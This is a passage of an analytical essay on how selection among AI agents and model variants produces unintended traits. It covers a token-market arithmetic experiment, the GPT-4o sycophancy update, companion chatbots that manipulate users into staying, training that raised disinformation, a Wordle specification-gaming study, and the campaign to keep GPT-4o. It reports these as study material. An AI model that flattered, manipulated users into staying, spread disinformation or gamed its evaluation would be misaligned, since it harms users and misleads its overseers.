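| Times the population was replaced | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Founding lineages left at the end (of 20) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
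| Final agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

No run of the token market ended above any run of the accuracy market in either accuracy or token use. The two traits moved together because the model usually gets products of five-digit numbers wrong without written steps. The researchers had switched off its separate thinking mode, so it could only work through those steps in text that counted as tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection did not create it. Accuracy fell as a correlated response to selection for short answers.

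Anyone can read the resulting prompts. Late prompts from the accuracy market include "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". Those from the token market include "You are a silent calculator", "Silence is mandatory" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". None of the fragments that Pilgrim and colleagues published contains an instruction to give wrong answers.

The change took surprisingly few replacements. At 0.74 removals per round, the accuracy market replaced between 18 and 19 agents in 25 rounds, less than one full population. This was probably enough because the founding prompts already differed. Agents whose prompts happened to encourage written working made a profit and stayed, while others failed early and were replaced by copies of the successful ones. In the token market, the average agent still lost 60 units per round at the end and would have gone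 bankrupt in its seventeenth round, so bankruptcies continued.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Chance can also eliminate lineages, and it removed about 13 of the 20 in the neutral condition. The accuracy market lost about 15 lineages with well under half as many replacements as the neutral condition, which suggests that selection eliminated most of them.

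### Selection or rewriting

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. The rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117, compared with 0.039 uncorrected). But ten runs are too few to rule out even a large effect, and a copying bias would not be surprising. A model that has to vary a two-sentence prompt will often add to it, and a longer prompt may lead the agent to write out more of its working. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude such a bias.

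If the bias is real, the fall from 37% to 10% understates the strength of selection in the token market, because selection also had to counteract rewriting's tendency to make agents wordier and more accurate. A better comparison is 10% against the neutral condition's 67%, since both conditions replaced almost exactly the same number of prompts.

In the accuracy market, selection and rewriting pushed in the same direction, so their effects are harder to separate. Final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral condition (94% against 67%), although the neutral prompts had been rewritten nearly three times as often. Token use did not differ significantly (443 against 383). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four market changes to selection and leave the accuracy market's longer answers unexplained.

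Each round had only one problem, so a run's final accuracy is the share of 20 related agents that solved the same sum. Comparisons between conditions are still fair because all three used the same problems. Comparisons between the first and last rounds are a little less reliable, since some problems may have been harder than others.

### Where the aim was

An AI system schemes when it hides its actions in order to achieve a goal of its own. These agents had no opportunity to do so. Nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback, remembered nothing from earlier rounds and could not communicate. The model that rewrote the prompts received only one prompt and an instruction to vary it, with no information about which market the prompt came from or how well it had performed.

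An agent might still have suspected that it was in a test, but it would have had the same reasons to suspect this in both markets, because the messages it received were the same apart from the inherited prompt. Only the researchers' rules about which prompts to remove and copy could make the two populations differ.

An aim can be in the agent, in the selector or in neither, and this experiment has an example of each. The aim of cheap answers started in the selector, which consisted of the rules for payment, removal and copying. By the last rounds it was also in the agents in a limited form, since their prompts required silence without giving a reason. Inaccuracy was an aim of neither the selector nor the agents. Someone inspecting the final prompts would have found the requirement for silence, but could have foreseen the wrong answers only by knowing how the model does arithmetic.

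### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage. The token market resembles it, because agents collected 100 units each for answers that were mostly useless. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves the term for models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training, and calls similar behaviour after deployment specification gaming. In both cases, a model exploits the fault. In the token market, no individual agent changed, so apart from random variation, a given prompt would have produced the same answers in round 25 as in round 1.

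*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which individual agents did change. The models, which again included Claude Sonnet 4.6, played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and remembered their earlier games. In this version, a model could find the hidden solution instead of guessing it. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered this trick, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Wiping the memory between games would have prevented this kind of learning, whereas the agents in the token market already had no memory.

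Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of universities that judge researchers by their number of publications, which encourages them to publish redundant or partial results. That is close to reward hacking, since the researchers know the criterion and respond to it. The token market worked like a second possible case, in which no researcher responds to the criterion but the quality of papers still falls because universities keep hiring the people who have always published quickly and carelessly.

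In both routes, the criterion misses what people care about. Pilgrim and colleagues say that they specified no reward function. That is true of what they told the agents, but they did write a rule that paid for any answer. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection on real success eventually makes up for a faulty evaluator. The token market had no such second standard, because solvency was the only kind of success and it did not require right answers.

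### How it differs from seeking survival as a means

The surviving agents in the token market could also be mistaken for agents that economised in order to survive. According to a well-known argument, *instrumental convergence*, capable AI systems will try to survive whatever else they want, because staying in operation, like having resources, is useful for achieving almost any goal. The argument applies to agents in a fairly demanding sense, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes roughly as systems that have goals and beliefs about the world and do what they believe will best achieve those goals.

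The argument is that, for a wide range of goals, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives, so agents with such goals are likely to pursue survival. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that something can be useful for a goal but objects that an agent need not pursue it, since agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same objection to survival. If an agent that also cared about human welfare could avoid shutdown only by causing a catastrophe, we would need more assumptions about its goals to conclude that it would resist. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that we should not think an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival.

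None of these objections applies to the token market, because nothing there depended on an agent's reasoning. The agents did not know they could fail. Those with terse prompts failed less often, so terse prompts became common. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) makes the general point that AI systems can become more prevalent because their behaviour helps them replicate, without intending to reproduce. For the same reason, the experiment is not evidence for instrumental convergence. An agent that wanted to survive would start saving tokens as soon as it learned the price, whereas these populations took several rounds of bankruptcies to change.

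### How far the result goes

The experiment shows that selection on prompts can make a population worse at its job without anyone intending it, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that written working improves accuracy, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. The correlations that matter most in practice are probably ones nobody knows about in advance, and this experiment could not test for those.

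The payment rule is the least realistic part of the experiment, because a customer who noticed that nine answers in ten were wrong would stop paying. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in some fields people cannot check the answers, or don't bother to, while almost everyone who runs AI systems pays for tokens. They suggest a further experiment that prices both accuracy and tokens. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how much checking would make the accurate agent more profitable. The typical final agent in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than its counterpart in the token market, but was wrong 6% of the time instead of 90%. It would earn more than its counterpart if each wrong answer cost more than about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer they caught, customers would have to check roughly two thirds of the answers. The estimate is rough because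 prompts between these two extremes might earn more than either.

The researchers also knew every agent's profit and always copied one of the top five, so the design is close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, as they acknowledge. Companies rarely know how profitable their competitors' prompts are. Because the researchers set the criterion and made the replacements themselves, they had as much control as a dog breeder, so the result cannot settle the dispute over whether deployed AI is still domesticated.

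The experiment used only one model, and others might respond differently. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents played a donation game over ten generations and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5, and decreased among those built on GPT-4o.

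Finally, the agents did not trade, set prices, read each other's answers or interact in any other way, so the experiment leaves out imitation, collusion and every other effect that agents can have on one another. The researchers prevented interaction to rule out strategy as an explanation. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), groups of three agents also had no memory beyond a single turn, but they could exchange messages and write to a shared store of text that gradually decayed, and they began to cooperate spontaneously.

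### Whether "goal" is the right word

Calling cheap answers a goal of the population makes sense if the word "goal" implies a prediction that could turn out wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a criterion. A system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it behaves. A firm would change its prices if customers became more sensitive to them, but a rock that happens to block a pipe would not move if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt if someone converted the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change. The paper therefore counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

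By this criterion, a single agent in the token market was not aiming at low cost, because it would have answered the same way under any payment rule. The population, together with the procedure for replacing its members, did adapt. Populations that started out alike moved in opposite directions under different payment rules, which is close to the test Kenton and colleagues have in mind.

The criterion also distinguishes low token use, which was an as-if goal in a fairly strong sense, from inaccuracy, which was a side effect that only looked like one. If the model had been able to multiply large numbers correctly without writing out the steps, the token market should still have favoured short answers, but there would have been no reason for accuracy to fall.

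A second definition, from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, does not mention agents. It defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. Field theory, an account of goals in the philosophy of biology, identifies goal-directedness by similar signs and holds that the guidance comes from outside the thing that moves. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) explains this view and criticizes it. On this view, the goal would be in the payment rule. But Pilgrim and colleagues started every run from versions of the same prompt and never disturbed a population partway through, so we do not know whether a market full of careful, wordy agents would also have ended in silence.

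Heylighen would reject the word "goal" here. He argues that goals come from an organism's need to maintain itself, which natural selection has turned into an internal drive. An animal that lacks water looks for it, while an AI system that loses its electricity stops. Organisms also have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that select in advance, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks that AI systems have no such mechanisms, since people select them for usefulness rather than survival.

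He is right that nothing in the token market was trying to achieve anything. Even so, "Silence is mandatory" resembles a very simple vicarious selector, because it made an agent avoid behaviour that would have led the market to remove that agent. The experiment also weakens his assurance that selection by users favours usefulness. Selection favours whatever the selector pays for, which in this case was an answer of any quality.

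Other critics doubt that there is a fact about which goal, if any, a system has. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having that goal. Whether such a description is meaningful depends on the observer's choices, such as where the system ends and its environment begins. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that the same behaviour often fits several similar goals. The token market's "goal" could have been few tokens, short answers or a high balance, since all three coincided there. These objections are a good reason to state an as-if goal as a measurable outcome and to say what would count against it. They are a weaker reason to stop using as-if goals,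 since experimenters can vary the payment rule and see which description still fits.

Biologists have had a similar argument about evolution. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha considers the first legitimate when the organism's traits evolved to serve a single overall purpose, but thinks the second often leads to confusion. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it. The token market gives some support to Okasha and Veit's caution. Its average agent was still losing money after 25 rounds, which would have surprised anyone who thought of the market as an agent seeking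 profitable prompts.

Andrew Critch also advises against calling such processes agents, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His example is a group of people who take turns leading the way to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person comes back. He recommends looking for whatever keeps the process on course, because changing one participant may achieve little. Changing one agent would also have achieved little in the token market. A careful agent that wrote 443 tokens per answer, the final average in the accuracy market, would have lost 343 units per round and gone bankrupt in its third round.

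## Selection for engagement

In the token market, a prompt's survival depended on solvency. For many chatbots, it depends on how much people use them. In an A/B test, a company shows each of several versions of a model or prompt to a random group of users and compares how often the groups come back or how long they talk. It then gives the best-performing version to everyone and starts the next round from there. Traits that make people return become more common, even if nobody at the company wanted them.

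Suppose a company tests five versions and keeps the one with the highest return rate. The selection term of the Price equation is the winner's score on a trait minus the average score of all five. If flattery and return rate have a correlation of 0.5 across the versions, and both follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. With twenty versions, the figure is about 0.9. Testing more versions to find one with a higher return rate therefore also increases, on average, the other traits that rise with return rate.

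### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

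Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday, April 24, and finishing the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

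OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the decision the same way. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style, while three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. None of the metrics available to the decision-makers measured flattery. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it, and the company then set out to add one.

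### Training and selection in the update

Training probably made HH flattering. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

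The A/B test, by contrast, selected among finished variants and helped decide which of them would reach the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. How much the test added to the flattery is unknown, because OpenAI has not published flattery scores for the versions that lost. If all the variants were equally flattering, training accounts for the whole change.

Both stages rewarded what users liked at the time, so the second was poorly suited to catching errors from the first. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Public complaints and the company's observations of the model's behaviour after launch led to the correction.

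User approval also influenced how OpenAI trained its models. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, report that GPT-4o learned from head-to-head comparisons of answers, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model was popular with users, so engineers kept using the data for later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

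### Flattery as a hitchhiking trait

By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Flattery might have spread because people came back for it, or it might have been a hitchhiking trait that spread alongside something else they came back for, such as better memory.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that support the first explanation. In one, 804 people read an AI's reply to somebody involved in a personal dispute. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that endorsed the user's actions or one that did not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic AI's answers about half a point higher on a seven-point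 scale, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Since the assignment was random, the sycophancy must have caused the difference. However, participants only said whether they intended to use the AI again after a single session, and the researchers did not measure whether anybody did.

Thumbs-up data can produce flattery in a less direct way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, found that people typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is likely to be flattering them or wishing them a good night. A model that learns to predict thumbs-ups from such data will score flattery highly, even if the user was pleased with an answer several messages earlier. Here flattery is a hitchhiking trait. HH could have acquired its flattery this way and then won the A/B test because people enjoyed the flattery.

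The rollback created a clearer case of hitchhiking. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore kept GG's flattery along with those gains.

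Grok 4.1 may be another example of flattery increasing under selection by users. In November 2025, xAI gave early builds to a growing share of its users without announcing it, and the new model won 64.78% of blind comparisons with its predecessor. Gizmodo reported that the new model's sycophancy score on xAI's own test was 0.19 or 0.23, depending on whether it reasoned before answering, compared with 0.07 for the earlier model. Users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for reasons other than sycophancy, since many other things about it had changed.

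### Competition for simulated audiences

An experiment can compare a model before and after it competes for approval, which is hard to do with a commercial product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personas, who each chose the message they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

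The table shows the results for text feedback. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original model | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
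| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

El and Zou found that a 7.5% gain in engagement for Qwen's social media posts came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gain means that the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons instead of the 50% expected by chance, while disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama also became more popular in the same task, but its disinformation fell by 28.9%. The paper's headline figures for the other tasks are a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. In both of these tasks, the gain and the harm come from different training runs.

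False claims increased in most of the runs, but their persuasiveness may not have been the reason. Under the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.08% of comparisons with the original model's, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Training on its own writing may have made the model less accurate, regardless of which messages the audience picked. A comparison group trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase is due to selection, as the neutral condition did in the market experiment.

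El and Zou's use of simulated audiences is another weakness. They checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but did no such check for elections or social media. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), simulated users favoured the same version as real users in 75% to 80% of cases across 40 A/B tests, but their personas came from records of real people's behaviour, whereas El and Zou's came from a collection of written dialogues.

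Their experiment also changed the weights of individual models, so it corresponds to OpenAI's training on thumbs-up data rather than the A/B test that HH won. It suggests that competing for approval can make a model less honest, but does not measure how often honest deployed variants lose to dishonest ones.

### Companion chatbots

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes experiments with real users of Chai, an app where people chat with fictional characters for company or entertainment. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a second model, trained on past conversations, picked the one to show. The chatbot's weights stayed the same, so the effects came from selecting among its replies. In one 30-day test, new users got a chatbot with one of three selection models or with none.

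| What the picker predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The picker that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back a month later. Selection for long conversations can therefore favour different replies from selection for returning users, so "engagement" is too vague to describe what a population of chatbots is moving towards. Irvine and colleagues did not report what the favoured replies were like, so we don't know which traits spread.

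De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied one such trait in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They tested six popular apps by chatting for four rounds, saying goodbye and recording the reply, 200 times per app. Five of the apps tried to manipulate the user into staying, in an average of 37.4% of replies, for example by saying that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

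To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies tested kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. People stayed because they were curious or wrote back because they were angry, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. Three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

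A company that selected chatbots by session length would therefore end up with more manipulative farewells. It is unclear whether the apps acquired them this way. Developers could have written them into the prompts, or the models could have learned them from romantic fiction. The low rate on Chai also weakens the selection explanation, since the company had openly optimised for engagement two years earlier. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from popular characters that the app displayed. If popularity selects for clinginess, less popular characters on the same apps should be less clingy, which would be easy to check.

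Nie and colleagues provide the longest record of deliberate selection for engagement. Meta produced 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and April 2025. It released the last eight to the public and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight increased both how regularly and how much people used the characters, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

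Other traits changed as well. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a benchmark of difficult maths problems, compared with 68% for the Llama model it was based on. Training on social chat might have lowered the maths score whatever Meta was selecting for, but a test of engagement would be unlikely to detect the decline.

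The twelfth version shows that an A/B test can also expose a fault. During training, a reward model used as a proxy for users' preferences rated the new version's responses above the old version's 70.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply. But Meta's index of the time or effort users spent on the characters fell by 2.9%, and the company adjusted its training data to reduce the emojis. OpenAI's A/B test had the opposite result because people liked HH's flattery, at least at first. Such a test can correct training only if the fault puts users off during the test.

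Meta also tried to stop training from favouring emojis by removing them from the text that the reward model scored. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to earlier messages in the conversations, whose style the model imitated. Training could also have increased emoji use indirectly, by rewarding an exuberant style that tends to include them.

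### Ordinary profit-seeking

Critics can object that none of this requires an evolutionary explanation. Companies earn more when people use their products more, so they look for versions that increase use. The objection is mostly right for Chai and Meta. Engagement was their stated aim, and they pursued it much as a dairy breeder pursues a higher milk yield.

Profit-seeking explains less about HH. It explains why OpenAI measured whether users returned each day, but the company had written guidelines against sycophancy and made an embarrassing retreat after releasing a sycophantic model. Someone who knew only what OpenAI wanted from its models would have predicted less flattery in the April update. A better prediction would have required knowing how the company chose between candidate models and what made people return.

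Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Flattery was a side effect that the company did not want but had been warned about, which makes OpenAI more responsible for the outcome than the phrase "unintended goal" might suggest.

Competition also limits how much a company can change its own criteria. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. If less flattering chatbots lose users to more flattering ones,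 the market selects among companies' policies, as Alchian described for firms. OpenAI still had choices, and one was to let users pick a personality for ChatGPT, so those who wanted warmth could have it without everyone else getting it too.

Human intentions will explain less of the outcome if AI takes over more of the loop of proposing and testing variants. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), an AI system suggested centring a large consumer brand's web forms and giving them a soft shadow. In a live A/B test, the new design brought in 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes the next strategies to test in industrial recommendation services. In both cases AI proposed the variants, but people still decided what counted as success.

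### Selection against flattery

Users and companies also select against flattery. Users rejected HH within two days, and others shared the Absolute Mode prompt to remove praise. OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less validating. In May 2026, it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in ChatGPT, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the model avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. Such questions tend to prolong conversations, so selection for engagement alone would probably have kept them.

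Most users' preferences are harder to determine. The A/B test gave HH to a sample of users, who liked it, but did not ask them about flattery. The people who complained were self-selected, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. Either group could be unrepresentative, and opinions may change as the novelty wears off. By February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, according to Fortune (2026), though some of them fiercely opposed its retirement. The low figure is weak evidence that most users don't want flattery, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and most people use whatever they are given.

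Companies could select for long-term use instead of session length, which would discourage manipulation if it eventually drives people away. De Freitas and colleagues tested part of this idea by showing 1,137 people one of the farewells and asking whether they would consider leaving the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the chatbot begged the user to stay, and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, the average was 43, which was not statistically different from the average for the neutral farewell. If people act as they say they would, selection for long-term use would remove the begging and the grabbing but keep the hint, which had held people in the conversation longest.

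## Selection for persistence

People who enjoy a chatbot may object when its developer tries to retire it. If the developer gives in, the model lasts longer, even though it did not try to. Variants can also last because other software depends on them, because nobody remembers to switch them off, or because users save them and restart them elsewhere. Any of these can leave a population in which the typical variant is hard to remove. Variants will get better at lasting only if somebody copies the survivors and some of the copies last longer than the originals.

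### Sorting and cumulative selection

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. Half are easy to switch off, and half are hard to switch off, perhaps because other programs rely on them. Each month the company removes 20% of the easy agents and 5% of the hard ones, and it starts no new ones. After a year, about 34 easy agents and 270 hard ones remain. The hard ones have gone from 50% to 89% of the total, although none of them has become harder to remove. This is *sorting*, in which the variants that are hard to remove are the ones left. Under the Price equation, this counts as selection because fitness includes a variant's own survival.

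In *cumulative selection*, which Richard Dawkins explained in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), survivors leave copies that inherit whatever helped the survivors last, and a few of the copies add to it. Suppose that evading removal takes ten features, each of which occurs independently in one new variant in ten. A company that wrote a million variants from scratch would have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing one with all ten. If it instead made 50 altered copies of the best variant in each round, and one alteration in ten added a missing feature without damaging the others, it would need only about ten rounds and 500 copies. Cumulative selection can therefore assemble a complex adaptation from parts, while sorting can only find one that already exists. It works only if copies keep nearly everything they inherit and each part helps before the others are in place.

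A population full of stubborn agents is therefore not evidence that stubbornness evolved. A better test is to compare new agents with the new agents of a year earlier. If only sorting is at work, both groups should be equally easy to remove. The accuracy market in the arithmetic experiment replaced few of its agents, so it probably relied mainly on sorting. The two processes can also happen in sequence. A developer who removes most copies of an unwanted variant may breed resistance if people keep copying the rest.

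### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o, the model behind the HH episode, is a well-documented case of user attachment prolonging a model's life. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access again. OpenAI announced a second retirement on January 29, 2026, and carried it out on February 13 despite further protests. The August protest had kept the model available for about six more months. Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) puts GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT at 641 days, the first 451 as the default model.

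OpenAI's explanation supports attachment as one cause. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers preferred its conversational style and warmth and needed more time to move their work to another model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found both motives among 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users also resented losing the choice. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are likely to feel more strongly than other users.

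Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts using Wu's categories. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion chatbots would explain the campaign as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Wu's counts only partly support that explanation, because 28% of the posts with reasons said no other model was an adequate replacement.

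Posting peaked around the February retirement, when the campaign failed, so the volume of protest does not explain the different outcomes. OpenAI said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that very few users still chose GPT-4o. Campaigners disputed the claim about usage. In one petition, they objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

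Attachment also seems to have given GPT-4o no advantage over other old models in the end. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, though the company gave special attention only to GPT-4o in its announcement. In its API, which developers use to run its models in their own software, OpenAI plans to shut down the last two general-purpose versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, together with GPT-4.1.

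The GPT-4o case is an example of sorting, and it is only one case. Cumulative selection would require later models to inherit what made GPT-4o hard to retire. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so these models did inherit a warmer style. But that style did not keep GPT-5.1 in service for long. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its release.

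Some observers see the campaign to keep GPT-4o as a warning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that companies will keep such models longer than is technically optimal, and that regulators need to act before attachment becomes widespread. The critic describes a real effect, but users trying to keep a model they like could produce it even if the model had no desire to survive.

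The campaign continued after it lost. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on February 28, and by October 11 the main petition had 23,930 signatures. 量子位 notes that the demands have shrunk from restoring the model, to publishing its weights, to promising not to delete them. Of these, publishing the weights would do the most for GPT-4o's persistence, because anyone could then run and copy the model and OpenAI could no longer retire it. Companies can also preserve models without a campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists, and it left Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January.

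### Personas that users copy

A persona can outlast its first conversation if the user saves a description of it and pastes that into a new chat. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), a LessWrong essay, described users who did this and also posted such descriptions for others to try. Lopez looked through at least hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and noticed a recurring sequence. A user, typically of GPT-4o, announced that a chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct character. The user then posted long statements by the chatbot about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, and often started a website or forum for it.

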